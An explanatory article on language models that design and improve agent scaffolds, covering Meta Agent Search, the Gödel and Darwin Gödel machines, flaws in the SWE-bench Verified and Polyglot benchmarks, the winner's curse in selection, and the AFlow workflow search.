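# Language models that design and improve agent systems

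## Language models, agent scaffolds and the search for better ones

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. To fix a software bug, for example, it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Engineers wrote the first agents by hand. Since 2024, several research groups have given part of that work to language models, which write a new agent, receive its score on a set of test tasks, and write another. In some of these systems, the agent revises itself.

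### How a model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. It keeps nothing between one call and the next, and on its own it can't open a file or run a program. Other code has to supply all of that, and surprisingly little code will do. Suppose a user reports that a date parser crashes on 29 February:

```
history = instructions + bug_report
for step in range(50):
    reply = model(history)
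    command = extract_command(reply)
    if command == "submit":
        break
    output = run_in_shell(command)
    history += reply + output[:10000]
```

On the first pass, the model receives the instructions and the bug report, and returns a command that searches the project for the parser. The loop runs the command, adds the output to the history and calls the model again with the longer history. The history now contains the file's name, so the next command can print the file. A later command edits it and another runs the tests. After perhaps fifteen passes, the model returns "submit" and the loop ends.

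A working agent can be small. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes an open-source agent whose core loop takes about 100 lines, gives the model only a command shell, and extracts commands from the model's plain text. The project's page on PyPI, where it publishes its code, lists a score of 74% on a standard set of programming tasks with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The trained model that the loop calls is the base model. The code around it is the scaffold, which papers from 2026 often call a harness, and the two together make the agent. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent as A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the base model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold. They split Σ into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In the example, the instructions are the prompt, the rule that keeps the first 10,000 characters of each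 output is a crude memory, the shell is the only tool, and the 50-step limit and the stopping rule are control logic.

Everything in the scaffold Σ is text in a file, so a model that can write Python can edit it, whereas changing the weights θ requires a training run. The model could add a line that runs the tests before submission, or put the whole loop inside an outer loop that makes three attempts and has the base model choose among them. Most work on automated agent design therefore leaves the base model frozen and searches over scaffolds.

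How much a better scaffold improves scores is less clear. In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own model evaluations, upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits (the caps on how much text a model may process). It reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly when it re-ran key models, but because it changed all three at once, the rise can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. The 74% from a 100-line loop also suggests that a strong base model may need only a simple scaffold.

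### What a search over agents consists of

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) gave this kind of work its name and described it as an optimisation problem with three components.

The search space is the set of agents that the method can represent. The search algorithm determines how the method moves through that set, and has to balance refining agents that score well against trying unfamiliar ones. The evaluation function scores each candidate, usually by its accuracy on a set of validation tasks, though it could also take in cost, speed or safety.

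Their main argument is that a search over code can reach agent designs that a search over prompts cannot. Earlier methods such as PromptBreeder evolved only the wording of an agent's prompts. Applied to the date-parser loop, such a method could rewrite the instructions, but the program would still make one call, run one command and append one output. It could not make the program call the model five times in parallel and take a vote, because the number and order of the calls are set by the control flow, which is outside the prompt. A search over code can change the control flow too. Python is Turing-complete, meaning that a Python program can carry out any computation that any computer can, so any arrangement of prompts, tools and model calls that someone could specify can be written in Python.

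That claim about what the space contains is true almost by definition, but it doesn't establish that a search will find the good programs there. The case for that depends on the language model writing them. Hu and colleagues point out that language models have already learned a great deal about code, but not about custom notations for agent graphs, and that people can read the resulting code. In their demonstration, Meta Agent Search, a fixed model programs new agents one after another. The model or agent that writes the new agents is the meta agent, and the agents it writes, which then attempt the tasks, are task agents.

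### The Gödel machine, and testing in place of proof

The idea of a program that improves its own code is much older than language models, and its most rigorous version involves no testing. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that starts with two pieces of software, an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The proof searcher contains axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's own initial code, and a utility function, typically the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

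u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's present state, Env the state of its environment, r(t) the reward at time t, and T the end of its lifetime. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. When it proves that making a certain rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search for other rewrites, so the proof must show that making this one now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber concludes that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and resources available. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and finite computing time, the machine can't prove that every good rewrite is an improvement, and it must ignore those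 it can't prove, however good they are.

Requiring proof that a change is an improvement rules out practically every change to an agent built on a language model. Whether a coding agent would do better with a tool for running tests, for example, depends on how a particular network with billions of parameters responds to the tool's output, and nobody has axioms from which to derive that. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool tuned for one set-up may confuse an agent in another. Their system has a coding agent edit its own source code, then scores the modified agent on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) calls the general pattern "evaluate-and-select", in which scores on tasks determine which agents the search keeps and which it develops further.

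A benchmark score gives less certainty than a proof because it is an estimate from a sample of tasks. It also covers only how well the agent does those tasks today, whereas Schmidhuber's utility function counts the whole future, including all the later rewrites that a present one makes possible. To bridge this second gap, Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at rewriting itself, because rewriting itself is a coding task. This assumption is plausible, but it makes their approach depend on the benchmarks.

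### The two benchmarks

Much of the research on self-improving coding agents reports results on SWE-bench Verified, on Polyglot, or on both.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the agent receives the issue's text and the code as it stood before the human fix, and has to produce a change. Some hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that nothing else has broken. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. The main SWE-bench leaderboard is open to any system. In the "bash-only" setting, every model works inside the same mini-swe-agent loop, so that differences in score come from the models. Scaffold search instead holds the model fixed and varies the loop.

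Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed the unfair ones, leaving these 500. Zhang and colleagues chose the set believing that all its tasks were solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the set, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI gives two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

One is faulty tests. OpenAI's reviewers audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. The sample included only problems that a strong model struggled with, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The faulty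 problems found make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%.

The other reason is that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three recent models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns on each problem. All three reproduced the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

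Faulty tests lower scores, so an agent that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%. Memorised fixes can raise scores, even on problems with faulty tests, because a model that has seen the original fix may also have seen the name the tests look for. Scores near the top of the scale are therefore a poor measure of skill.

The damage to research on scaffolds is smaller, but real. Such research compares two scaffolds around the same frozen model, so both can draw on whatever the model memorised. The difference between their scores should therefore be more reliable than either score alone. It isn't perfectly reliable, because a scaffold that makes several attempts at each problem gives the model more chances to recall a fix, and the resulting gain looks exactly like one from better engineering. OpenAI also tested models from around the end of 2025, so its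 audit does not settle how much the older models in the first self-improvement papers had memorised.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which it said showed fewer signs of the problem. In a later post, it reported that frontier models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Polyglot comes from the makers of Aider, an open-source programming assistant. They had seven models attempt all 697 exercises that the teaching site Exercism offers in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and kept the 225 that three or fewer of the models solved (Aider, 2024). Most involve writing one file from scratch, whereas a SWE-bench task may need edits to several. OpenAI's o1 had the best score at launch in December 2024, with 62%. A copy of the leaderboard from March 2026, in Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, lists GPT-5 at 88.0%, so this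 benchmark too has limited room for higher scores. Researchers still use it; *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), for example, scores its final agents on 145 Polyglot exercises.

Under Polyglot's standard rules, a model that fails its first attempt receives the test results and may try again, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page. Zhang and colleagues allow only one attempt, without feedback, so their figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's. They chose Polyglot partly because it is obscure and therefore less likely to be in training data. But the exercises are on the public internet, and OpenAI's audit did not examine them.

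### Why the best of many scores is too high

Even a benchmark with perfect tests and no leaks would give misleading results if a search used it carelessly. Running an agent on hundreds of tasks is expensive, so searches score most candidates on a few dozen and keep the highest scorers, whose scores reflect luck as well as skill.

If 80 agents can each truly solve 40% of tasks and each is scored on 50 tasks, the standard error of one score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. With independent errors, the highest of the 80 scores is on average about 2.4 standard errors above the mean, or about 57%. A researcher who started with one of these agents and reported the top scorer would announce a gain of about 17 points, even though no agent is better than another. On fresh tasks, the top scorer would drop back to about 40%. With 500 tasks per agent, luck alone would still raise the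 highest score to about 45%.

Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, or the winner's curse. As *WingBench* (2026) puts it in a different setting, the search for better aircraft wings, the overstatement grows with the number of candidates and with the variance of the errors. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out its size for systems that revise themselves. When the tasks used for selection are fresh, the best of K candidates overstates its true gain on average by

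(1 − h²) · σ · κ

where σ is the spread of the measured scores, κ is how many standard deviations the best of K random draws lies above the mean (about 2.4 for K = 80), and h² is the share of the spread that reflects real differences between candidates. In the example h² is zero and the whole lead is luck. Suppose instead that half the spread were real, with the same noise as before. The winner would then score about 64% and truly be worth about 52%. The search would have found a better agent, and would have doubled the size of the improvement in the telling.

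Harmful changes can be accepted in the same way. Suppose a single edit truly lowers an agent's score by 7 points, and the measured change has a standard error of 7 points. About one time in six, the edit will appear to raise the score, and by the paper's formula the apparent gain in those cases will average nearly 4 points.

The assumption of independent errors makes the 57% somewhat pessimistic. Searches usually test every candidate on the same 50 tasks, so an easy set raises all the scores together without favoring any candidate. But the effect does seem to occur in practice. The best Polyglot agent that Zhang and colleagues found solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search and 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the agent they started from scored 14.0% and 14.2%. The winner's curse predicts this pattern of a drop for the selected agent and none for the unselected one. But the agent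 could also have adapted to those 50 tasks, since each new version was developed from the logs of earlier attempts at them, and these figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, the score on the full benchmark still rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Researchers can avoid reporting an inflated score by testing the search's final agent on held-out tasks, which are used only for that test. This doesn't stop the search from selecting an agent that scored well by luck and building later agents from it. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) tried averaging 16 validation runs at every selection step. The mean final test score across searches rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best final agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%.

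### The question behind the experiments

A model that answers a single prompt and then stops is hardly an agent, but its answer may be the source code of one. Such a model could have written the eight lines at the start of this section. Most of the resulting agent's ability might still come from the base model it calls, in which case the model that wrote the code added little. The experiments can help determine whether a system that is not itself a strong agent can output one, provided readers check who or what wrote the agent, which model it calls, and how it scores on tasks that were not used to select it.

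## Meta Agent Search: a fixed model that programs new agents

In Meta Agent Search, Hu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the meta agent, which writes new agents, and the older, cheaper GPT-3.5 as the model those agents call. GPT-4's weights, its instructions and the loop that calls it stay the same, and only the archive of earlier agents in its prompt grows. Hu and colleagues leave improving the meta agent to future work.

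### One turn of the search

GPT-4 doesn't start from a blank file. Hu and colleagues give it a framework of fewer than 100 lines, which formats prompts, sends them to GPT-3.5 and unpacks the replies. GPT-4 then has to write only one Python function, called `forward`, which takes in a task and returns an answer. A simple one, in abridged notation, might look like this:

```
def forward(self, task):
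    answers = []
    for i in range(5):
        answers.append(solver(task, "Think step by step, then answer."))
    return judge([task] + answers, "Weigh these and give a final answer.")
```

Here `solver` and `judge` are both GPT-3.5, called with different instructions. The designer decides how many calls to make, what to ask for in each, and which text to pass from one to the next.

Before the first iteration, the archive already contains hand-designed agents and their scores. One uses chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason before it answers. Another uses self-consistency, which collects several such answers and combines them by a vote or a further call. Others have the model criticise and revise its own answer, or have several copies debate. Each iteration then runs as follows:

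1. GPT-4 receives a description of the domain, the framework code and the entire archive, with an instruction to propose "interestingly new agents". It returns its reasoning about an idea, a name for the agent, and the code of `forward`.
2. In a first reflection step, GPT-4 compares the proposal with the archive. If it finds the design too similar to an earlier one, it proposes another. It also looks for mistakes and possible improvements.
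3. In a second reflection step, it checks the code against a list of common implementation errors that Hu and colleagues compiled.
4. The loop runs the new agent on the validation questions. If the code crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and attempts a repair, up to five times.
5. The loop adds the agent and its score to the archive, whether the score is good or bad.

The loop has no numerical measure of novelty, so GPT-4 judges whether an agent is new. The feedback is also limited. GPT-4 is given an agent's score, such as 41%, but not which questions the agent failed or how. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the running logs contain a lot of information that their search doesn't use. A later method built on the same plan, *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026), searches for ways to organise an agent's memory and gives its meta agent the interaction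 logs as well as the success rates.

At the end, the algorithm returns the whole archive rather than a winner. Someone still has to choose which agent to report.

### The best agent on ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that each show a few coloured input grids with their outputs. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues took easy puzzles with grids no larger than 5×5, used 20 for validation and 60 for testing, and ran every agent five times on each. An agent answers by writing a Python program that carries out the rule. The framework supplies two tools: one checks which example pairs a program reproduces, and the other runs it on the test grid.

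The search ran for 25 iterations. Its best agent, which GPT-4 named the "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent", combines ideas from four earlier designs. Like the agent from iteration 3, it writes several answers by chain of thought, refines each, and combines the best. Iteration 5 introduced several kinds of feedback, iteration 11 introduced expert critics that judge particular traits, such as efficiency and simplicity, and iteration 12 introduced comments that imitate a human reviewer's. The feedback ideas did not produce high scores when they first appeared. Hu and colleagues regard them as stepping stones, ideas that become useful only once a later design combines them.

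On a given puzzle, the finished agent first calls GPT-3.5 five times for five candidate programs, and drops any that reproduce none of the examples. Each surviving program gets one set of human-style comments and one set from each of three critics, for efficiency, readability and simplicity. GPT-3.5 then revises it three times. Finally the agent sorts the programs by the number of examples they reproduce, gives the top three to one last call, and submits whatever program that call writes. If all five candidates survive, this takes

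5 + 5 × (1 + 3 + 3) + 1 = 41

calls to GPT-3.5. Chain-of-thought prompting makes one, and self-consistency draws five answers.

In the published code, the agent joins all the comments before each revision, splits them into words, and puts the words into a Python set "to avoid redundancy". A set has no order and keeps one copy of each item, so a comment such as "check the last row before the first column" could reach the reviser as "row first the check column before last", mixed with the words of every other comment. The human-style and expert comments also stay the same through all three revisions, although the program they describe has changed. And the agent accepts a revision that reproduces at least one example, even if the previous version reproduced more.

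The scrambled comments seem unlikely to have made this agent good. Trying five programs and testing them on the examples could explain much of its lead, and Hu and colleagues report no run without the feedback steps. So the history of the four ideas shows that GPT-4 reused earlier designs, but not whether the reused parts helped.

The lead is small in absolute terms. The agent solved 13.7% of the 60 test puzzles (about eight), while self-consistency, the best hand-designed agent, solved 8.0% (about five).

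Some of this lead probably comes from selection. Hu and colleagues scored every agent in the search on the 60 test puzzles. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hu's team confirmed the published result was the highest of these scores. If 25 agents could each solve 8% of the puzzles, the best would score about 11% on 300 attempts by luck alone. An effect of that size would account for about half of the lead, but it isn't an estimate of the real inflation, because the agents surely weren't all equally good.

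### Reading, mathematics and science

For the other experiments, Hu and colleagues ran a separate 30-iteration search on each of four question sets. DROP asks about written passages, MGSM consists of school mathematics problems in several languages, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and GPQA has multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. The first three used 128 questions for validation and 800 for testing. GPQA is smaller, so it used 32 for validation and 166 for testing, and each agent answered its questions five times. The archive started with seven hand-designed agents. They also ran a method that optimises only an agent's prompt, and repeated their search with an empty archive.

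| Test | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt optimisation | Meta Agent Search | Same, empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP, F1 score) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics (MGSM, %) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| Multi-task (MMLU, %) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Science (GPQA, %) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains in reading and mathematics are large, at 13.6 and 14.4 points. The other two gains, 3.7 and 3.0 points, are about the size of the margins of error on the scores. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 knew enough to answer the reading and mathematics questions but made mistakes that a good scaffold could catch, while no scaffold can supply missing knowledge of chemistry. That seems plausible, particularly for science, where guessing among four options would score 25%.

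If the four figures were also the highest of 30 test scores, luck could add around 3.5 points in mathematics and in the multi-task test, a little over 3 in science, and less than 1 in reading. That could explain the whole advantage in science and nearly all of it in the multi-task test, but not the advantage in reading or mathematics.

Surprisingly, the search found a better mathematics agent when it started without any human designs (the empty-archive column). That agent scored 67.5%, 14 points more than the one found when the search started with them. Hu and colleagues think the absence of familiar patterns encouraged GPT-4 to explore more widely. But the difference could also be chance variation between searches. The margins of error, about 3.5 points here, don't rule this out because they only reflect the sampling of questions.

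Another weakness of the comparison with hand-designed agents is that the agents were not limited to the same amount of compute. An agent found by the search may call GPT-3.5 many more times per question than the hand-designed agent it beats, and extra calls alone can raise a score. The advantage in reading and mathematics may be real but due in large part to these extra calls.

### Transfer to other subjects and other models

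Hu and colleagues ran the three best mathematics agents, unchanged, on other tests to check whether the agents had only adapted to quirks of one set of questions. On GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, the best of the three scored 69.5%, against 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. On a harder version of GSM8K, the scores were 31.2% and 18.0%. On a reading test, one of the mathematics agents scored 71.9, higher than every hand-designed agent but well below the 79.4 scored by the agent designed for reading.

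The three designs transferred well to similar problems and to reading, but made little difference elsewhere. On the multi-task test, the best of them scored 67.0% against 65.9%, a difference within the margins of error. The agent that had come first in mathematics scored only 62.4%, below plain chain of thought. In science, all three scored below the best hand-designed agent.

Hu and colleagues also moved three ARC agents from GPT-3.5 to stronger models. They chose the three by their test accuracy with GPT-3.5, so the test puzzles were partly used to select the agents. Scores with the new models are still partly independent evidence, because an agent that was lucky with GPT-3.5 is not especially likely to be lucky again with GPT-4. The best of the three scored 37.0% with GPT-4, compared with 23.0% for the best hand-designed agent. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores were 48.3%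 and 39.3%.

The Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent ranked first with GPT-3.5, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell slightly behind simple self-criticism, and a design with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement ranked first. Hu and colleagues infer that GPT-3.5 is poor at evaluating answers and needs elaborate help, while stronger models do better with less help. A search that tests its agents with a weaker model may therefore select scaffolding that a stronger model doesn't need.

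These figures also help separate the designer's contribution from the base model's. With plain chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 solved 17.7% of the puzzles, more than the 13.7% solved by the best agent it had designed when that agent ran on GPT-3.5. But when GPT-4 ran inside one of its own designs, it solved 37.0%, about twice its score with the simple prompt. In this limited sense, a model did output something more capable than itself. The output was a procedure for calling the model many times and checking its work, and most of the ability still had to come from the model being called.

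### Does the designer learn from its archive?

The ARC agent's development suggests that GPT-4 studies its earlier designs and builds on them. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested this by changing which designs the meta agent receives. The experiment used the same four sets of questions, again with GPT-4 as designer and GPT-3.5 as worker, and ran 30 iterations under each of three rules for selecting those designs.

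Under the original, cumulative rule, the prompt contains every agent so far. Under the parallel rule, it contains only the seven hand-designed agents that the search started with, so new designs don't build on one another. Under the evolutionary rule, it contains the seven highest-scoring agents so far. El and colleagues then chose the agent with the best score on the search questions and scored it on separate test questions. The table gives the averages over three runs, with the best hand-designed agent for comparison.

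| Test | Best initial agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Multi-task | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The search produces better agents than the ones it starts with, even on new questions. But showing GPT-4 all its earlier work gave worse results than showing it none. The cumulative column has the lowest average of the three searches, when it should have the highest if GPT-4 were learning from the archive.

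It is safer to conclude from this result that the archive did not visibly help than that it did harm. Nearly three quarters of the gap between the cumulative and parallel rules comes from mathematics, where the scores varied a lot from run to run. If the spreads that El and colleagues give are standard deviations, the 10.6-point gap in mathematics is about two standard errors, which is only suggestive with three runs. On the other three tests, the gap is between 0.7 and 1.6 points.

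El and colleagues conclude that selecting good earlier designs improves results. The evolutionary rule, which selects them, did beat the cumulative rule. But on the test questions it did no better than the parallel rule, which ignores the archive, scoring 55.2 against 55.9. On the questions used for selection, the evolutionary rule was slightly ahead, at 60.3 against 60.0. Both rules scored lower on the test questions, as one would expect when designs are picked for their scores on the selection questions.

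The experiment doesn't isolate why the full archive might be a hindrance. The instruction to be new may become harder to satisfy sensibly as the list of existing designs grows, so that GPT-4 turns to contrived ones. This fits the results in mathematics, where the 15 best agents from a cumulative search averaged 22.4% on the search questions, compared with 39.8% for those from a parallel search. A longer prompt could also make GPT-4 worse at writing working code.

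El and colleagues did not test ARC, so their results don't refute the ARC lineage, but it now looks like weaker evidence. A designer that ignored its archive might also have proposed a panel of expert critics, because such panels were already common in published work on agents and the hand-designed agents in the starting archive included a debate between roles.

El and colleagues also examined whether the many discarded agents could be useful. If one agent were good at algebra and another at geometry, for example, a program could send each question to the right one. To check, they listed each agent's scores on the individual search questions and calculated how similar the lists were. The agents mostly succeeded on the same questions, especially under the evolutionary rule.

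The similarity measure makes good agents look alike, as the paper notes. Two agents that each solve 90% of the questions must agree on at least 80% of them, however differently they work. A second measure that also counts shared failures showed similar trends. Yet 95.3% of the mathematics questions used in the search were solved by at least one of the 90 agents from the three parallel searches, while the best single agent averaged only 56.2%. Some of that difference is luck over many attempts, and a program that chose among the agents would have to predict which one would be right. But combining the agents may help more than the similarity figures suggest.

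This evidence covers one family of methods, in which a model proposes an agent, receives a score and proposes another. It doesn't show that every archive is useless, or that a designer with access to detailed logs would fail to learn.

### When a designed agent pays for itself

Hu and colleagues spent about $500 on each run of search and evaluation for ARC and about $300 for each other domain, mostly on GPT-3.5 calls to score the candidates. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many questions the resulting agent will answer. El and colleagues compare the cost per correct answer.

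Let C be the cost of the search. The designed agent costs c1 per question and has accuracy a1, while the hand-made agent costs c0 and has accuracy a0. After n questions, a correct answer from the designed agent has cost on average (C + n·c1) / (n·a1), and one from the hand-made agent c0 / a0. Setting the two equal gives the break-even point:

n = C / (c0·a1/a0 − c1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search costs $300. The hand-made agent costs 10 cents per question and gets 50% right, and the designed agent costs 11 cents and gets 60% right. The hand-made agent therefore costs 20 cents per correct answer. At that rate, 60% accuracy would cost 12 cents per question, so the designed agent saves 1 cent per question, and the savings cover the cost of the search after 30,000 questions.

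If the designed agent instead costs 13 cents per question, the denominator is 12 − 13 = −1 cent, and there is no break-even point. Each further question adds to the loss. Even if the search had been free, a correct answer would cost 21.7 cents instead of 20. The designed agent can pay for itself only if accuracy rises by a larger factor than the cost per question (a1/a0 > c1/c0).

Agents designed by these searches tend to fail that condition because they make so many calls. El and colleagues found a break-even point only on the reading and multi-task tests with the parallel rule, at roughly 15,000 questions. On the other tests, and with the other rules, no number of questions was enough to break even. Accuracy under the parallel rule rose most on the mathematics test, by a factor of 1.35, but the agent still did not break even, so its cost per question must have risen by at least about that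 much. The agent for the multi-task test must have been nearly as cheap as the one it replaced, because it broke even with accuracy only 1.08 times as high.

The best ARC agent does no better by this standard. It makes at least six calls per puzzle, even when all its first attempts fail, and up to 41 otherwise. Its accuracy is 2.3 times that of chain of thought, which makes one call. If calls cost about the same, each correct answer costs more than with chain of thought, however many puzzles the agent is run on.

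Cost per correct answer isn't always the right standard, though. It assumes that a wrong answer does no harm and that someone can tell right answers from wrong ones, and El and colleagues say that it best suits tasks where answers are easy to check. If instead each correct answer is worth a fixed sum v, the designed agent pays off after

n = C / (v·(a1 − a0) − (c1 − c0))

questions, again provided the denominator is positive. With v = $1, the 13-cent agent from the example gains 10 cents per question in correct answers and costs 3 cents more, so it recovers the $300 after about 4,300 questions. A company that badly needs the right answers may sensibly pay for a search that the first formula rejects.

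### Stronger models and longer tasks

The 2024 scores are now out of date. The science agent, which took 30 iterations and $300 to find, scored 34.6% on GPQA with GPT-3.5. When Jwalapuram and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the same benchmark, it scored 87.1% with plain chain of thought. It remains unclear whether the same search still helps when the model that designs the agents and the model they run on are both strong.

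Jwalapuram and colleagues ran Meta Agent Search for the full 30 iterations on GPQA with GPT-5 in both roles. The designed agent scored 85.2% at a total cost of $832, while self-consistency with five answers scored 87.4% for $46. The gap is small, and the comparison slightly favors self-consistency because the table reports its best result from several sets of runs, but there is no sign that the search has an advantage. Its validation scores often peaked early and then fell. Designs that included a self-consistency vote scored 1.3 points above the average design, while more elaborate forms of cooperation between roles added almost nothing.

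This isn't so surprising, because the "Efficiency Expert" and the "Readability Expert" in the ARC agent are the same GPT-3.5 with a different line in the prompt. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that when all the roles in a workflow share one base model, a single agent that plays them in turn within one conversation can match the workflow's performance at lower cost.

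Hu and colleagues describe all their tasks as single-step question answering. The agent receives the complete question at the start and returns one answer, and none of the calls it makes in between changes anything outside it. ARC is the only task with outside feedback, which comes when the framework runs a candidate program on the examples. By contrast, an agent that repairs a date parser has to deal with the consequences of its earlier edits. The 2024 experiments include no tasks of that kind, so we can't conclude from them whether Meta Agent Search can design an agent for such work.

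Jwalapuram and colleagues came closer with two harder benchmarks, again using GPT-5. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software bugs than SWE-bench Verified, the designed agents solved 27.2%, compared with 57.1% for self-consistency. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires research across a fixed collection of documents, the designed agents scored 67.6% and self-consistency scored 83.9%. To save money, they cut the search to five iterations on the first benchmark and ten on the second, so these results are weak evidence of what a full search would find. They also did not test complex shell environments.

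Another of their experiments shows that Meta Agent Search can miss a very good agent even when its search space contains one. They wrote a set of problems that require looking up share prices in long tables and calculating several investors' profits. The researchers built an agent by hand that divides this work into separate steps and coordinates them with ordinary Python code, and it scored 96.5% with GPT-5. The agent from a ten-iteration Meta Agent Search scored 20.2%, while self-consistency scored 57.0%.

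Later systems do design agents for interactive work. *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used five environments, including a simulated household and an online shop, where an agent takes up to 30 steps and each action changes what it can do next. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default, both designs the agents and runs them. To design them, it uses records of what each agent did and keeps a list of recurring failures, the repairs it has tried for each, and whether they worked. Meta Agent Search's archive, by contrast, holds only code and scores.

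Jiang and colleagues chose the final agents by validation score and tested them on held-out tasks, where their method beat the strongest of five alternatives by 25.2% on average. Removing the failure list or the planning step that uses it lowered performance by as much as 40.7%. Meta Agent Search was not among the five alternatives, so it is unclear how it would have done in these environments.

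## Workflow search and models trained to write agent systems

In the four systems described here, a language model designs agent systems but does not edit itself. Meta Agent Search used a fixed GPT-4, which wrote each new agent from a prompt containing all the earlier ones. Later systems changed how the designer searches or trained it for the task. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) kept an ordinary commercial model but organised its attempts as a tree. *MAS-GPT* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write a complete program for each query in one call. *Weak-for-Strong* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to design programs for larger models over several rounds.

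In the table, the executor is the base model that the finished program calls.

| System | Designer | Executors | How it designs | Designer compared with executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | mainly GPT-4o mini | up to 20 rounds, with scores and error logs | stronger |
| MAS-GPT | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | Llama-3-70B and four others | one call per query, no feedback | smaller than Llama, far weaker than o1-preview |
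| Weak-for-Strong | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini | ten rounds, with scores and error examples | weaker, by intention |

All three produce workflows, which are programs that fix in advance which model calls to make and how to combine the replies. A workflow still counts as an agent, but it has much less freedom than the date-parser agent, which lets the model choose each next command.

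### How AFlow searches

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues blame Meta Agent Search's weak results on the archive in its prompt, which keeps getting longer. Their system, AFlow, instead uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is a blank workflow that sends the question to the executor once. Every other node is a complete workflow, made by changing its parent.

The designer can use ready-made operators, such as one that writes and runs Python, one that tests code and repairs it, and one that picks the most consistent of several answers. It writes prompts and the Python code that connects the operators. A random fifth of the questions serves for validation, and the rest for testing. Each round has four steps:

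1. **Selection.** The algorithm picks a parent at random from the three best workflows so far and the blank one, favouring high scores.
2. **Expansion.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives the parent, the changes already tried on it and their results, and logs of its wrong answers. It makes one change, such as adding an operator or rewording a prompt.
3. **Execution.** The executor runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions, and the algorithm averages the scores.
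4. **Recording.** The algorithm stores the change with the parent, and notes whether it raised the score.

The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top three have stopped improving for five rounds. The probability of choosing workflow i from n candidates is

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where sᵢ is its score and s_max the best score. The first term gives every candidate some chance, and the second favours the leaders. In a search on MATH, a set of competition problems, the three best workflows after round 14 had scores of 55.1%, 53.8% and 53.1%, and the blank one had 48.7%. With λ = 0.2, α = 0.4 and scores in percentage points, the probabilities are about 43%, 27%, 22% and 8%. If the scores enter as fractions, such as 0.551, the exponentials hardly differ and each workflow has about a 25% chance. So the units decide whether the search favours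 its best workflows at all.

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search uses the result of each trial to update the value estimates of the node and all its ancestors, so the search returns to branches that have led to good results. AFlow instead selects a workflow only by its own score, so a mediocre workflow is no more likely to be selected when its descendants score well.

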